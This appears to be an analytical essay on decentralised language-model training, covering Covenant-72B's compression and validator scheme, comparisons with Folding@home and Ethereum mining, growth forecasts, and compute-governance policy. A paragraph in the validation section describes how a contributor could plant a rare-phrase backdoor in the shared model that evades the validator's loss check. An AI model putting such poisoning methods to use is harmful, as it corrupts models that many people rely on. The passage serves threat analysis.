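| Consilience | Internet, approved contributors | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 49.0% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 69.6% |
| K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 69.3% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 71.3% |

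### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience

Prime Intellect followed its four-node DiLoCo experiment with INTELLECT-1 in 2024. Up to 14 nodes, each with eight H100s, took part at once. The company approved every contributor. Each node trained independently for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then exchanged updates with the others at 8 bits per number. With 14 nodes, the exchange took 8.3 minutes on average, so the chips computed 82 per cent of the time.

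Those figures suggest that each node uploaded at roughly 300 megabits per second, nearly eight times the upload speed of a typical home desktop. An update for 10 billion parameters takes up 10 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. With the standard sharing method, each of the 14 nodes would send about 18.6 gigabytes in 8.3 minutes.

Meta's LLaMA-2-7B is the data-centre model closest to INTELLECT-1 in the amount of computation used for training. It used 40 per cent more and scored higher on all seven tests. The gap was widest on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, where INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent and LLaMA-2-7B scored 41.7 per cent. The two models also learned from different text, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from training over the internet.

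Consilience ran on Psyche, a network built by the AI company Nous Research. The company's paper *Democratizing AI* presents Psyche as a way for anyone to help train language models on mixed hardware around the world, much of which now sits idle. However, Lidin and colleagues list Consilience as open only to approved contributors. Its nodes exchanged heavily compressed updates after every step, while nodes in the other runs worked alone for many steps at a time.

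Consilience used more than three times as much computation as LLaMA-2-7B and scored lower on every test. On MMLU it got 24.2 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This is weak evidence against Psyche's method, because the run was still going on, models often improve a good deal in the last phase of training, and the scores come from a rival project.

### The machines behind Covenant-72B

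The company Covenant AI ran its project through Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in cryptocurrency for AI-related work. As on Ethereum, the pay comes largely from newly created coins. Anyone could register, download the current model and submit updates.

Each participant, or peer, needed eight B200s to have enough memory. Training a 72-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter takes about 1,150 gigabytes. Eight B200s have roughly 1,440 gigabytes in total, but eight H100s have only 640. An owner of RTX 3090s would need 48 of them to reach 1,150 gigabytes, and would have to connect them well enough to act as one machine.

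GPU memory was tight even on B200s. Error feedback requires a record of unsent changes, which contains as many numbers as the model itself. Peers kept this record in main memory during training. To exchange updates, they moved it onto the GPUs and moved the optimizer's running averages off to make room.

A peer's server, with eight B200s, would cost about $560 a day to rent at the $2.90 per chip per hour that HIVE obtained for its B200s in May 2026. It draws up to about 14 kilowatts, 19 times as much as the typical six-card machine that mined Ethereum. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100s by the 16-bit measure, so each peer alone exceeded the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues propose for a single site.

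The run used updates from up to 20 peers in each round and 16.9 on average, or about 135 B200s if each peer had the minimum. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different peers in total. They treat this as a lower limit on the number of participants because a Bittensor identity can pass from one owner to another. But one owner could hold several identities, as many SETI@home volunteers had several computers, so fewer than 70 people or companies may have taken part.

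In each round, a peer trained alone for 30 steps, covering 11.8 million tokens. At that rate, an average of 16.9 peers would need about 5,500 rounds to process 1.1 trillion tokens. Each round lasted a little over 21 minutes, so the run would have taken 81 days without interruptions. Renting the contributing chips at HIVE's price would have cost about $760,000.

The run continued despite churn, but its schedule was disrupted. Training normally starts with large corrections to the model and makes them gradually smaller, so the organisers have to know the number of steps in advance. The main phase would have needed about 139,000 steps with 20 peers, but it needed about 164,000 with 16.9. Around step 80,000, the team saw that too few peers were taking part to finish on the original schedule, so it held the size of the corrections steady for 13,500 steps before letting it fall again.

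The peers spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing, by the team's measurement, but their chips averaged only about a quarter of their peak speed. Each peer did about 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP in a 20-minute round, or 530 trillion FLOP/s per chip, while a B200 can reach about 2,250 trillion at 16 bits. In a data centre, 40 per cent of peak is common. Some of the shortfall may have come from waiting, because the 20 minutes were fixed and a fast peer could finish early.

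Hobbyists could have matched the run's total computation with about 2,300 gaming cards, each sustaining 30 trillion FLOP/s for 81 days. But those cards could not have joined the run, because none had enough memory to hold the model.

### Two gigabytes per update

Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, which combines DiLoCo's long periods of separate work with strong compression. Each peer divides its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. It rounds each of these to 2 bits and adds 12 bits to give its position in the block. A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 it would take at full 32-bit precision. Because peers exchange updates only once every 30 steps, total traffic is about 4,400 times less than if they sent full gradients after each step.

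In Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo, 2-bit updates had ruined the model. SparseLoCo probably avoids this through error feedback, which saves what compression removes from each update and adds it to later ones. The saved amount is reduced by 5 per cent each round so that old changes gradually fade. Most of the compressed message consists of the positions of the values being sent. A more efficient code could in theory give each position in about 7.4 bits, but the SparseLoCo team found that such codes took too long to compute.

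Each peer uploads its update to its own space on Cloudflare, a commercial storage service, and the other peers download it from there. The peers don't need to connect to each other directly and can upload at different times, but the whole run depends on one company's servers.

The reported times for these exchanges are hard to reconcile with the reported connection speeds. Lidin and colleagues write that an exchange among 20 peers took 70 seconds on average, with each peer limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. But a compressed update for 72 billion parameters contains 15.75 gigabits, which would take about 143 seconds to upload at 110 megabits per second.

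| Assumed upload and download speeds | Sending one update | Receiving 19 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 110 and 500 megabits per second, as reported | 143 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 110 and 500 megabytes per second | 18 seconds | 75 seconds |
| 39 and 92 megabits per second, a typical desktop | 6.7 minutes | 54 minutes |

At the reported speeds, uploading alone would take twice as long as the whole exchange did. Even the best possible encoding of the positions would only cut the upload to 96 seconds. The times fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second rather than megabits, which would make them eight times as fast. Uploads would then run at 0.9 gigabits per second and downloads at 4, speeds that an office or a small data centre can buy but few homes have. If the published speeds are right, the peers can't have been computing more than about two thirds of the time.

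Even with the necessary chips, peers on typical home connections would have computed only about a quarter of the time. Most of the delay would come from downloads, which grow with the network because every peer fetches every other peer's update. With 200 peers, a connection of 4 gigabits per second would need 13 minutes per round. A server could add up the updates and send out the total, but each peer sends a different selection of numbers, so the total would have far fewer gaps and compress less well.

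### Scoring the contributions

Covenant AI did not vet the peers, so it needed a way to find out which ones were doing useful work. In its system, Gauntlet, a machine called a validator evaluates the peers' updates and selects which ones go into the model.

1. The validator gives each peer a portion of the training text. Portions may overlap.
2. After each round, it runs quick checks on every update, for instance that the peer is still active and started from the current version of the model.
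3. For some of the peers, it applies the update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on a small sample of text:

   score = loss before the update − loss after the update.

4. It measures this twice, once on the peer's own portion and once on text that the peer was not given. If the update helps more on the other text, the peer gets a negative score.
5. It combines the results with the peer's record from earlier rounds, using a rating system designed for multiplayer games.
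6. It publishes a list of the best peers, up to 20, and everyone downloads and averages those peers' updates.

The fourth step is meant to catch copying. A peer that trained on its own portion should improve the model slightly more on that text than on other text. Its update might, for example, lower the loss by 0.004 on its own portion and 0.002 elsewhere. An update copied from another peer should do no better on the copier's own portion than elsewhere, so it will fail about half of these comparisons. The chance of a copier passing ten in a row is about one in a thousand, so the validator keeps a record across rounds.

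Gauntlet also guards against a single oversized update. If 19 peers submit updates of size 1 and one submits an update of size 100, the large update would outweigh the other 19 combined in a plain average. Gauntlet scales each update relative to the median size, so the large one would count about as much as each of the others.

An average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of those updates went into the model. About 31 per cent therefore went to waste, which is less than under BOINC's basic check but much more than under adaptive replication. Covenant AI wanted some surplus so that another peer could step in at once when one left. But about three of the 20 places stayed empty on average, even though there were on average enough active peers to fill them all, so the validator probably also rejected many updates for poor quality.

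### Why a mining share is easier to check

A mining pool can check a share by repeating one guess, which any laptop could do, and the result is yes or no.

A validator has no correct value to compare a language model update with. It could repeat the peer's calculation, but this would take another eight B200s for 20 minutes, and small differences in rounding might still make an honest result look wrong. BOINC dealt with rounding differences by comparing results only between machines of the same type. That might work for Covenant-72B, whose peers had similar chips, but repeating every calculation would double the cost of the run.

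Measuring the loss takes less computation. If the validator tests an update on two samples of 200,000 tokens, before and after applying it, it has to process 800,000 tokens. It runs only the forward pass, which takes a third of the computation of training. The peer trained on 11.8 million tokens, so its work took about 44 times as much computation as the check. For a mining share, the ratio was 16 million. The validator also has to hold the whole model, which takes up 144 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

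The score is also a statistical judgement, so a peer can exploit it by doing less work. If a peer stops after 20 of the 30 steps, its update will still reduce the loss, only by less. The validator detects this by ranking peers against each other, which works as long as enough of the others complete all 30 steps. If most peers stopped early, whether independently or because one owner ran them, the ranking would look normal.

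Sabotage is harder still to detect. A peer could train its copy of the model to behave normally on ordinary text but do something harmful when it sees a rare phrase. The validator's samples are very unlikely to contain that phrase, so the update would lower the loss on them and could earn a good score. Averaging it with 19 honest updates would weaken the effect, but the peer could add a little more in every round. A false result sent to Folding@home damages one simulation, while a bad update becomes part of the single shared model that all peers continue to train.

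Participants also have to trust the validator. Covenant-72B was open to anyone with the hardware, but the validator decided whose work counted, and Covenant AI chose the model, the training text and the schedule. It was therefore only partly decentralised by Kryś and colleagues' definition, in which nobody is in central control. Lidin and colleagues list alternatives to this kind of open participation as future work, along with recruiting a wider range of machines.

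A company that owns all the machines doesn't need any of these checks. In November 2026 Core Automation carried out a training run across two clusters 9,000 miles apart. A signal takes at least 72 milliseconds to travel that far through optical fibre, about twice the delay of an ordinary home connection, but low-communication training can tolerate a delay of several seconds. The run is evidence that a single owner can manage the problem of distance, but it doesn't tell us whether strangers can work together.

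### How good Covenant-72B was

The fairest comparison in the table is between Covenant-72B and K2, an openly documented model from the LLM360 project that used about 15 per cent more computation. Covenant-72B did better than K2 on three of the seven tests and worse on four, and their average scores are almost equal. LLaMA-2-70B used 77 per cent more computation than Covenant-72B and did better than it on five of the tests.

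| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (applying simple science facts) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
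| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

These scores show that a model trained this way can be sound, which Consilience had left in doubt, but not that it is as good as the same model would have been if trained in a data centre. LLaMA 2 came out in 2023, and better collections of training text have appeared since. Covenant-72B was trained mostly on one of these, a filtered set of web pages called DCLM, and then on 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material that included instructions, code and mathematics. Lidin and colleagues think their model lagged on some tests more because of differences in text and training methods than because it was trained over the internet, but those differences may also explain why it led on others.

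Training many copies of a model separately and combining them may take more computation than ordinary training. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to DiLoCo implies that 17 copies need about twice as much computation as one to reach the same loss. SparseLoCo is a different method, and in small experiments on identical text it did better than ordinary training on the science tests and MMLU. Only training a 72-billion-parameter model both ways would settle whether SparseLoCo needs extra computation at that size, and nobody has done so.

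After the run, the team turned the model into a chatbot by training it on another 14.8 billion tokens, mainly of conversations and exercises. It beat K2's chatbot on only four of 13 tests. It scored 64.7 per cent against 45.5 on following precise instructions, but 63.9 against 79.0 on school arithmetic problems. This stage took place outside the network, so the scores are better evidence about the choice of exercises than about pooled hardware.

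### Smaller jobs for outside machines

Other projects lowered the hardware requirement by giving each machine less demanding work. In 2025, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 with reinforcement learning, using outside nodes only to generate answers while separate machines updated the model. If a node drops out, only its unfinished work is lost, as with Leela Chess Zero's games. The model started from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained, so most of its ability came from conventional training.

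Answers are also easier to check than updates. Software can mark the answer to a mathematics problem, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the node used the right model, and a dishonest contributor might save money by running a smaller one. To catch this, a checker can run the finished answer through the real model and compare the internal values with a short record that the node has to supply. The check takes much less time than generating the answer, because the checker can process all the tokens together, while the node has to run the model once for each token. But a node still has to hold the whole 64-gigabyte model, which takes three RTX 3090s.

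Pluralis Research, which splits a model between machines, opened a run to volunteers. Training a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 128 gigabytes of memory, so six 24-gigabyte GPUs could just hold it. Splitting the model makes volunteers depend more on one another. A machine holding a few layers produces only intermediate values, which can't be used without the other layers. In Covenant-72B, each peer delivered a complete update that the validator could test in isolation.

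CrowdGPT, which started in 2026, is the closest of these projects to Folding@home because it uses people's gaming PCs. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* describes a model with about 658 million parameters, less than a hundredth of Covenant-72B's size. (One line of the description gives 502 million, but the listed dimensions add up to about 658 million.) The project published the model with random starting values so that participants could download identical copies and train them together.

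A model of that size needs about 10.5 gigabytes of memory for training, which is too much for the 8-gigabyte cards that many Ethereum miners used but fits on a 12-gigabyte card. The internet connection is a smaller obstacle than it was for Covenant-72B. A full 16-bit update would take four and a half minutes to upload from a typical desktop, or about 4 seconds with SparseLoCo's compression.

If a model fits on a gaming card, a single card can train it. By a common rule of thumb, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which for CrowdGPT means 13 billion tokens and 5 × 10^19 FLOP. One card that sustains 30 trillion FLOP/s could do this in 20 days. A hundred cards could at best do it in five hours, or train on far more text, but they couldn't train a model too large for one card unless the project split the model between them.

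CrowdGPT attracted so many people that its server crashed, much as Folding@home's six servers had failed to keep up with its volunteers in March 2020.

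## What the past networks imply for the AI compute that could be gathered

Covenant-72B ran on about 135 B200s at a time. Folding@home and Ethereum gathered GPUs by the hundred thousand and by the million. In December 2025 Epoch AI used past networks of that size to judge how far decentralised training could grow. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Folding@home reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Over 100 days that comes to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the training of GPT-4 or Llama 3.
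2. Bitcoin's miners run equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy a gigawatt AI site, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.
3. Decentralised networks could therefore grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. With longer runs as well, they could train models on 50 to 5,000 times as much computation.
4. That leaves room for several more years of fast growth, but probably not enough to catch the leading companies this decade.

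### Folding@home as a training cluster

The 2.43 × 10^18 figure is the website's 50-day total in x86-equivalent FLOP/s, which is not a unit used for AI chips. The three-day count in native operations gives about 0.53 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that rate, 100 days of computing comes to 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's total.

Even the three-day count assumes that every machine ran continuously. If the volunteers' computers ran 60 per cent of the time, as Anderson estimated for desktops, the total falls to 2.7 × 10^24.

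Training many copies of a model separately wastes some of that. Epoch AI's estimates of the extra computation, which reach sixfold for 10,000 copies, fit the formula

extra computation = M^0.195

for M copies. With 280,000 copies, one for each GPU in the three-day count, the factor would be 11.5. Nobody has tested anything close to that many, so this is a very long extrapolation.

| Folding@home for 100 days | FLOP |
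|---|---|
| Epoch AI's calculation | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Native operations, three-day count | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| The same machines working 60% of the time | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| What one data centre would need for the same result, if the network trained 10,000 copies | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| The same, if it trained 280,000 copies | 2.4 × 10^23 |

Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP across about 17 copies of the model, or roughly 2.8 × 10^23 after the same kind of discount. On these assumptions, the volunteers' GPUs of 2020 would have done about as much training in 100 days as 135 B200s did in 81.

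Limited memory would also have made it pointless to train one copy of the model on each GPU. A 24-gigabyte card, which few volunteers had, can train a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. Using 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that small would take some 300 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as DeepSeek used. The project would have had to split each copy across dozens of cards. That would reduce both the number of copies and the loss, but add traffic between the cards.

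The calculation also assumes that the network stays at its peak for more than three months, but much of the enthusiasm in 2020 seems to have lasted about one month.

On the other hand, 0.53 × 10^18 FLOP/s is a speed for protein simulation on old cards, and gaming cards are much faster now. Nvidia's specifications rate the RTX 3070, from late 2020, at 40.6 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit matrix arithmetic that AI training uses. If 280,000 volunteers ran cards like that 60 per cent of the time and got 40 per cent of the rated speed, they would perform 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, before any loss from separate copies. Epoch AI's total is therefore too high for the network that existed but reasonable for the same number of people with newer cards, so Folding@home is better evidence of how many owners will lend a GPU than of how fast those GPUs will be.

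### What Bitcoin's $30 billion shows

Epoch AI estimated the value of Bitcoin's equipment from figures that the mining company IREN gave investors in November 2024. IREN said that adding 10^18 guesses per second cost $30 million. About $18.9 million of that paid for ASICs, and the rest paid for 15 megawatts of power supply and buildings at $750,000 per megawatt. The whole network made about 943 × 10^18 guesses per second, so it would cost $28 billion at IREN's price. This is the cost of building the network new, and many miners have older machines that are worth less.

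The price given for a gigawatt AI site is about right. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that a 1.1-gigawatt site with 700,000 H100-equivalents had cost $35 billion.

None of the mining equipment could do the AI work, though, and the buildings are far too basic for it. A developer charges about $12 million per megawatt for an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, or 16 times what IREN spends on a mining hall. The $30 billion is therefore evidence only that a network with no central owner can attract investment on that scale if it pays people to take part.

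An AI network would have to pay hardware owners as much as they could earn elsewhere. At the ratio above, $30 billion buys about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 260,000 B200s. Renting that many B200s at the $2.90 an hour that HIVE gets would cost nearly $7 billion a year. There is a precedent for paying that much, since Ethereum was paying its miners at about that rate just before the Merge, mostly in new coins. But people bought ether for reasons unrelated to the miners' hardware, and a training network would need either a coin with the same appeal or customers for its models. The chips used to train Covenant-72B would have cost about $3.4 million a year to rent, roughly 1/2,000 as much as the 260,000 B200s.

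The large Bitcoin miners that moved into AI leased their sites to single companies on long contracts. A pooled network would have to outbid those companies, which could promise a steady income.

### The range of 30 to 3,000

A network with one-thirtieth of Folding@home's 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s would run at about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. This is close to the roughly 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s that Covenant-72B's peers together averaged.

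Epoch AI also gives a much higher number, 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, for Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B. It calls this the "effective throughput", but it looks like a theoretical maximum. An average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and if each had eight B200s, their combined 8-bit peak would be about 8.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If Templar had run at that speed, Folding@home would have been less than three times as fast, and the range could not have started at 30.

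The lower end of the range, measured against the actual speed of Covenant-72B's peers, depends on which GPUs the volunteers are assumed to have. The GPUs of 2020, working 60 per cent of the time, would have been 4 times as fast as those peers, and the same number of RTX 3070s would be nearly 40 times as fast. The upper end of 3,000 times is based entirely on Bitcoin, so it holds only if someone provides the funding.

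### Conversion into H100-equivalents

Kryś and colleagues left open how much computing power consumer GPUs could supply for AI, and called for a precise estimate. Card specifications allow a rough one:

H100-equivalents = number of cards × speed of one card / speed of an H100.

Both speeds have to be at the same precision, and the choice of precision matters more for gaming cards than for data-centre chips. The table gives the manufacturers' peak speeds in trillions of operations per second.

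| Chip | Ethereum guesses per second | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RX 580 (2017) | 30 million | 6.2 | 6.2 | not supported |
| RTX 3070 (2020) | 62 million | 20.3 | 40.6 | 163 |
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 121 million | 35.6 | 71 | 284 |
| H100 (2022) | | 67 | 989 | 1,979 |

An H100 is about 3 times as fast as an RTX 3070 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic but 24 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, because most of the H100's circuits are for multiplying matrices of low-precision numbers.

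Ethereum's hash rate is a better starting point than its number of cards, which is uncertain. Each row of the next table describes a fleet that would have made all of the network's 874 trillion guesses per second in September 2022. The mixed fleet averages 45 million guesses per second per card, the speed that best fits the evidence.

| Fleet | Cards | H100-equivalents at 32 bits | At 16 bits | At 8 bits |
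|---|---|---|---|---|
| All RX 580 | 29 million | 2.7 million | 180,000 | 90,000 |
| RX 580 and RTX 3070 mixed | 19 million | 3.7 million | 440,000 | 780,000 |
| All RTX 3070 | 14 million | 4.3 million | 580,000 | 1.2 million |
| All RTX 3090 | 7 million | 3.8 million | 520,000 | 1.0 million |

The 16-bit column applies to training, and a fair central estimate is about 440,000 H100-equivalents. If ASICs made 30 per cent of the guesses, the estimate drops to about 310,000. The 32-bit column would apply to work such as protein simulation, for which the miners' cards were equivalent to several million H100s.

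The 8-bit column needs more care. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines H100-equivalents at 8 bits, and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* substitutes the 16-bit speed for chips that lack 8-bit support. Measuring at 8 bits doubles the RTX 3070's rating, because Nvidia halves its gaming cards' speed in the 16-bit mode that suits training but not at 8 bits. However, the card's 8-bit circuits handle only whole numbers. These are useful for running a finished model, but training normally needs decimals.

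Folding@home was far smaller. Its native speed of 0.53 × 10^18 FLOP/s equals that of about 540 H100s at 16 bits. If all 280,000 of its GPUs had matched the GTX 980, the network would have equalled 1,400 H100s. Some volunteers had newer cards with matrix circuits, but even if every GPU had been an RTX 2080 Ti, the best gaming card of the time at about 54 trillion FLOP/s, the network would have equalled only 15,000 H100s. The true figure was probably between 1,000 and 5,000.

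### Today's chips and the largest site

The largest AI data centre in late November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, came second with 1,019,000. On paper, the GPUs that mined Ethereum would have amounted to 30 per cent of Colossus 2, and Folding@home to well under 1 per cent. It would take 36 million RTX 3070s to match Colossus 2.

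For more than three years after Ethereum's miners switched off, no single AI site matched their combined 16-bit speed. According to Epoch AI, the largest site had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and the record passed 440,000 only in December 2025. Cottier (2026) found in *Largest AI Data Center* that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a fleet that stopped growing in 2022 was bound to fall behind.

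The worldwide total is larger still. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The mixed Ethereum fleet equals 2 per cent of the chips sold, and the share is smaller now because the total has kept growing. It tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were added that year, and Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate the total would have been a little over 40 million by the end of September 2026. Gaming cards would add to these totals, which cover only dedicated AI chips.

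Epoch AI mentions this stock as another possible source, since many of the chips may stand idle for long periods. It doubts, with good reason, that a decentralised project could obtain much of it. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The leading AI developers used only part of the total, but the owners also rent chips to other customers, so the rest isn't necessarily idle. An owner who can rent out a B200 for $70 a day gives up far more by lending it than a gamer does by lending a graphics card overnight.

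### The growth forecast and the runs since

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The compute used in frontier training runs had grown about fivefold a year and was around 1,000 times larger. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up after five and a half years, in the middle of 2031.

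Epoch AI did not expect the faster trend to last that long. It wrote that with room for 50- to 5,000-fold growth, the current pace could continue for three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, 50-fold growth takes only 1.3 years and 5,000-fold growth takes 2.8 years. Three to six years is correct for fourfold annual growth, the rate at which decentralised training was gaining on the frontier. The longer period is therefore correct only if the ceiling also rises about fivefold a year. With a fixed ceiling, the fast growth would end between the spring of 2027 and the autumn of 2028. By then frontier runs would be far above even the Bitcoin figure of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, so the correction strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion.

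Covenant-72B, a run of 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, was already under way when Epoch AI made its forecast. Twentyfold growth from that size would have meant a run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Among completed runs with outside contributors, Covenant-72B is still the largest for which the developers have published a full account. Unless somebody has finished a much bigger one since, decentralised training has fallen well below the trend.

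The completed runs suggest slower growth too. Covenant-72B used 8 times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which finished about 15 months earlier. That is growth of roughly fivefold a year, no faster than that of frontier training runs. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and one large project could change the estimate.

Most of the earlier growth came from better hardware. DeDLOC's 40 volunteers in 2021 used gaming cards and free cloud accounts, whereas each of Covenant-72B's peers supplied eight of the best chips on the market. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes, but only to generate answers. No training project has yet attracted anywhere near as many hardware owners as Folding@home did, and Folding@home's numbers are the reason to think there is room to grow. CrowdGPT recruits the same kind of owner as Folding@home, but its model needs about a ten-thousandth of Covenant-72B's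 computation.

Nobody outside the companies knows how large the leading training runs of 2026 were. The largest run that Epoch AI could estimate by July was still xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Data centre sizes give some idea of the gap between leading runs and decentralised ones. At 30 per cent of its 8-bit peak, Colossus 2 could perform all of Covenant-72B's computation in about nine minutes. Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralised training will not reach the frontier this decade looks more likely to be right now than when it was written.

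### Many owners and one owner

A company with many data centres faces a much easier problem. In its article on power, Epoch AI designed a training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with spare capacity. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

The sites in the design exchange full gradients after every step instead of using low-communication training. They are connected by 4,800 kilometres of new fibre, with a capacity of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second between neighbouring sites. A step takes about 4.8 seconds and the exchange about 0.22 seconds, so the distance lengthens the run by at most 5 per cent. The network would cost around $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the price of the buildings. An ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits per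 second could do the same for a model of only 560 million parameters, while the model in the design has 72 trillion.

So a single owner can buy the bandwidth it needs. Google has split training between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested it between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus when they can get enough power for it, because every extra site needs its own permits and staff and adds more ways to fail.

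A project that pools hardware from many owners needs no new power plants, since its members already have electricity, but each member can refuse, leave or cheat. Folding@home and Ethereum show that the right appeal or payment can persuade a great many owners to join. They provide little evidence about companies such as Google, which already have the chips.

Pools of small holdings would also be harder to regulate than the distributed training in Epoch AI's design. The smallest site in that design would draw 300 megawatts and hold about 110,000 GPUs, enough to exceed even the reporting threshold in the defunct Executive Order 14110, so a per-site threshold covers this kind of training quite well.

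### Two readings for policy

One view is that governments can safely ignore small holdings of chips. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments might regulate computing power, consider worries about decentralized training overstated. Even counting all their sites together, only about a dozen companies own enough chips to train a frontier model. Governments can track those companies' purchases, and cloud providers know who rents from them in bulk. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI adds that the internet is too slow and unreliable to train a frontier model on ordinary computers.

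The history of pooled hardware mostly supports this view. The whole Ethereum mining fleet took seven years and billions of dollars in rewards to build, and it would make up less than a third of today's largest site. Recruiting strangers is also very public, because people have to hear about a project before they can join it. Separate training wastes computation, perhaps most of it when there are thousands of participants.

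Networks can also grow quickly. Folding@home gained 400,000 devices in two weeks. When *Transformer*'s article was published, the largest model trained with DiLoCo had 10 billion parameters. Projects have since trained models with more than 70 billion parameters using outside contributors, and more than 100 billion using linked clusters. According to the article, reinforcement learning could make the problem harder because it needs less communication.

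The other view, which Epoch AI draws from its own forecast, is that as training needs less communication, the total number of chips begins to matter, wherever they are. A rule that works by watching large data centres can affect only the models that decentralised projects can't train. Kryś and colleagues worry that authorities would find decentralised training harder to detect, and might have nobody to order to stop it, because no single operator could switch off a fully decentralised network. They still expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead and export controls to remain useful, because a project that communicates rarely has to do just as much calculation.

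Scher and colleagues set their limit of 16 H100-equivalents with this second concern in mind. A set that size costs about $500,000, so hardly any individual would exceed the limit by accident. It would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level at which their draft requires monitoring. They expect inspectors to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be hard to enforce.

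The limit also covers memory, at 1,280 gigabytes, and gaming cards reach that threshold before the one for speed. A mining farm would reach it with 160 8-gigabyte RTX 3070s, which together are only as fast as 6.6 H100s. HIVE's and Hut 8's halls would have far exceeded the limit. Much of the Ethereum network, though, may have consisted of machines like the typical six-card one, which was well below the limit, with 48 gigabytes and a quarter of an H100's speed.

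The disagreement is largely about how much training a rule should allow. Heim and Pilz have frontier models in mind, and the largest run with a public estimate used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The draft agreement forbids training above 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times lower. The pools people have assembled so far are too small to matter at the frontier, but not at 10^24 FLOP. Training Covenant-72B took almost half that much compute, using about 135 B200s at a time. Inefficiency doesn't keep a run under the limit, because the limit applies to all operations performed, whether or not they improve the model.

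Covenant-72B is still a poor example of small holdings, because every peer exceeded the limit for a single site and the draft would have required each peer's chips to be in a monitored facility. No project has come close to 10^24 FLOP with machines below the limit.

How long that remains true depends partly on how fast algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year. To keep the same level of ability out of reach, the limit would have to fall just as fast, from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.6 after three years. Fourteen RTX 3070s, or a little over two mining machines, have that much 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Their draft instead restricts research into better training methods, so that the limit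 would not have to fall that far.
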